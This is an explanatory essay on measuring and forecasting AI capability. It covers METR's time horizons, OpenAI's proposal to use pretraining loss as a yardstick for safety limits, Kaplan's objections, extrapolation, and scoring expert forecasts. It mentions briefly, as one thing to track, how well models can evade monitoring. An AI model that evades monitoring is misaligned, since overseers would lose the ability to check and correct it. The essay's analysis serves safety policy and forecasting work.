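*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ. The gaps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are both 15 points only because the test makers built the scale that way. Likewise, a ten-point gain on the index in 2024 equals one in 2026 only because of how the index was built. A head teacher also can't tell from a ten-point gain whether a model has stopped inventing quotations.

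### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI, uses a unit that needs less explanation, the time a task takes people. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them. A task's length is the average (geometric mean) time of those who succeeded. METR then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts its success rate at 50%. The model itself may need only minutes to do a task of that length.

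Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and follows the simple curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + task length / horizon)

For example, a model that succeeds 50% of the time at tasks that take a person four hours might succeed 80% of the time at one-hour tasks and 20% of the time at 16-hour tasks. For 90% reliability, the tasks could take a person no more than about 27 minutes. Describing this model as having a four-hour time horizon could therefore mislead people into expecting it to complete four-hour tasks reliably.

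METR's horizon estimates rose from about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. The second figure is rough because few of METR's tasks are that long, and for many of the longest METR had to guess how long a human would take. When it revised its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that the newest models could already do most of them. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon is beyond the longest ones and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. The full title of METR's November quarterly update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

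The human completion times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow.

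Equal multiples of human time also don't add equal difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

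METR chose its tasks to represent research and software engineering, so its time horizon can't be applied to other work, such as loading a dishwasher, which takes an adult only minutes.

### Pretraining loss, OpenAI's proposed yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes measuring models by how well they predict text, which requires no test questions. Pachocki argues that AI's intelligence comes mainly from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large amount of text. The paper therefore recommends that developers track this measure and use it as a shared basis for safety standards.

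Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, and its loss measures its prediction error. To calculate the loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. If the model gave three such tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and the perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between roughly two equally likely tokens.

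OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The table shows figures from Pachocki's post, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the right token.

| Model or stage | Loss | Right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
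| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Further "transformative capabilities", according to OpenAI | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. But a non-specialist could learn little from the loss figures in the table. The right token's typical probability rose by only seven percentage points between GPT-4 and a model that produced new mathematics, and no one could tell from that increase that new mathematics would result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

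Companies also can't compare their models' losses directly, because they use different test texts and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "photosynthesis" a probability of 20%. If the first model treats the word as one token, its loss on the word is 1.61. If the second splits the word into four tokens, its average loss per token is 0.40, though it predicted the word no better.

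### When did progress speed up?

METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures drew the most attention. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

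A steep trend over less than a year may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research almost at once. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. If gw is right, progress is fast partly because OpenAI is catching up, and it should slow once OpenAI has done so. Another possible explanation is that recent models trained on more code, which is what OpenAI tests them on. Ivanov checked publicly downloadable models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and found that losses on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together, which makes this explanation less likely.

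Other measures give different dates for the acceleration. The first two rows of the next table come from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which separates Epoch AI's index by company. The third row is METR's estimate, as reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

| Measure | Start of faster progress | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's models | Mid to late 2024 | About 2 times |
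| Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's models | Late 2025 | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's own index | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

People disagree about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR thinks that AI's help with research probably caused much of it, though it has no decisive evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got a boost from training its models to reason, as OpenAI had a year earlier. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because AI's help could grow as the models improve, whereas a company can adopt a training method only once.

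Even the 2024 acceleration doesn't appear on every measure. Epoch AI found none on an index made from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not concentrated on that kind of work in recent training.

OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but the capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this discrepancy arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures only next-token prediction, while a benchmark score also depends on what a model achieves by writing at length.

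### Kaplan's objections

Pachocki also proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

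His first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its attempts to solve problems and write code. The figures below are Kaplan's examples as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the index is Anthropic's.

| Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
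| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their index values differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but only the third-highest index. The index also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses. Anyone who followed loss alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, probably the biggest change in AI between 2023 and 2025.

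The second objection is that companies could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. The third is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous.

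Among 19 downloadable reasoning models in Ivanov's study, the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year at constant loss, about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best downloadable models improved. As a rough estimate, then, a limit on loss might at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because companies would presumably put more effort into the other methods.

Kaplan's proposal began with one number but returns to a short list. Kaplan would track overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are partly capability areas, chosen for their danger rather than their place in human psychology.

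### Extrapolating a number

A forecaster can extend a continuous number into the future. If a time horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching 160 hours, about a month of human work, would take 3.7 doublings, because 12 × 2^3.7 is about 160. The forecast date depends on how long each doubling takes.

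| Doubling time | Basis | Growth per year | 160 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019–2024 | 3.3 times | April 2028 |
| 4.3 months | METR's trend since 2023 | 6.9 times | June 2027 |
| 3.6 months | *METR Time Horizons* | 10 times | March 2027 |

The three dates span 13 months, although they share the same starting point and formula. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fastest pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of computing budgets and can't keep growing as quickly. An error in the starting point has a smaller effect. If 12 hours is too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the model needs another 1.2 doublings, which delays the second date by about five months.

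A larger doubt is whether time horizons measured on METR's tasks hold for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from the Epoch index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years at 4.3 months each. Some gap was to be expected because the companies' tasks differ from METR's, but an employer should care more about the internal figures.

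Raw benchmark scores are worse for extrapolation than either the horizon or the Epoch index. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit every six months and the item response formula applies with a = 1. A score that starts at 5% will rise to 13%, 28%, 51%, 74% and then 89%. Someone who drew a straight line through the first two scores would predict 45% for the last one, about half the true figure.

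The OECD's levels can't be extrapolated. If a panel had rated language at level 2 in 2020 and level 3 in 2024, a straight line would put level 4 in 2028. But reaching level 4 includes learning continuously during use, and the time systems took to get the meaning of sentences right doesn't indicate how long that will take. The scale does identify which capability is missing. An education ministry that plans to give every pupil an AI tutor could watch for systems that learn from a pupil's corrections, and wait until it has seen one before signing a ten-year contract. The Epoch index could rise by 30 points without showing whether such a system existed.

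Forecasters can get some of the benefits of both approaches by measuring a named limitation on a continuous scale. They can plot the share of answers that are invented, or the share of dishes a robot loads without breaking them, and extrapolate the trend as they would for time horizons. The forecast date would then be for something the ministry or a restaurant owner cares about.

### Asking experts to anticipate breakthroughs

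Extrapolation fails when a score has not begun to rise. A system that learns nothing during use scores zero on that ability every year, and a straight line through those scores predicts zero forever. The OECD hopes its planned monthly panel of experts will do better by noticing when researchers start working on problems they had considered too hard, which may happen well before any benchmark improves.

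For continuous learning, a panellist might first notice several research groups publishing on the subject, then a shared benchmark, then the first results better than zero. A policy maker who heard of the first sign could have a few years' warning. But these signs reflect research effort, as do the document counts of Tolan and colleagues, and researchers may work on a problem for decades without solving it. The OECD would therefore learn more by also asking for dated probabilities, such as the chance that a chatbot will remember and apply a month of corrections by the end of 2028.

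The OECD could then score the answers. A common rule is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the chatbot appears in time, an expert who said 90% scores 0.01 and one who said 60% scores 0.16. After a few dozen questions, the OECD would know which experts to listen to and whether the panel tended to expect too much or too little.

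Recent experience suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts made over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

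Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. The OECD's first group of experts was probably too cautious about its adult skills tests as well.

Revenue and benchmark scores are easy to count, and Naam's comparison suggests that forecasts about everyday work may instead overestimate progress. Progress was also faster than expected over the eighteen months, so the record can't show how the same people would do in a slowdown. The record is still moderately encouraging for a panel like the OECD's, because AI specialists came closer than skilled forecasters without that knowledge. However, the specialists were better at judging how fast AI would improve, and the OECD would be asking them the harder question of which limitation AI will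 overcome next.
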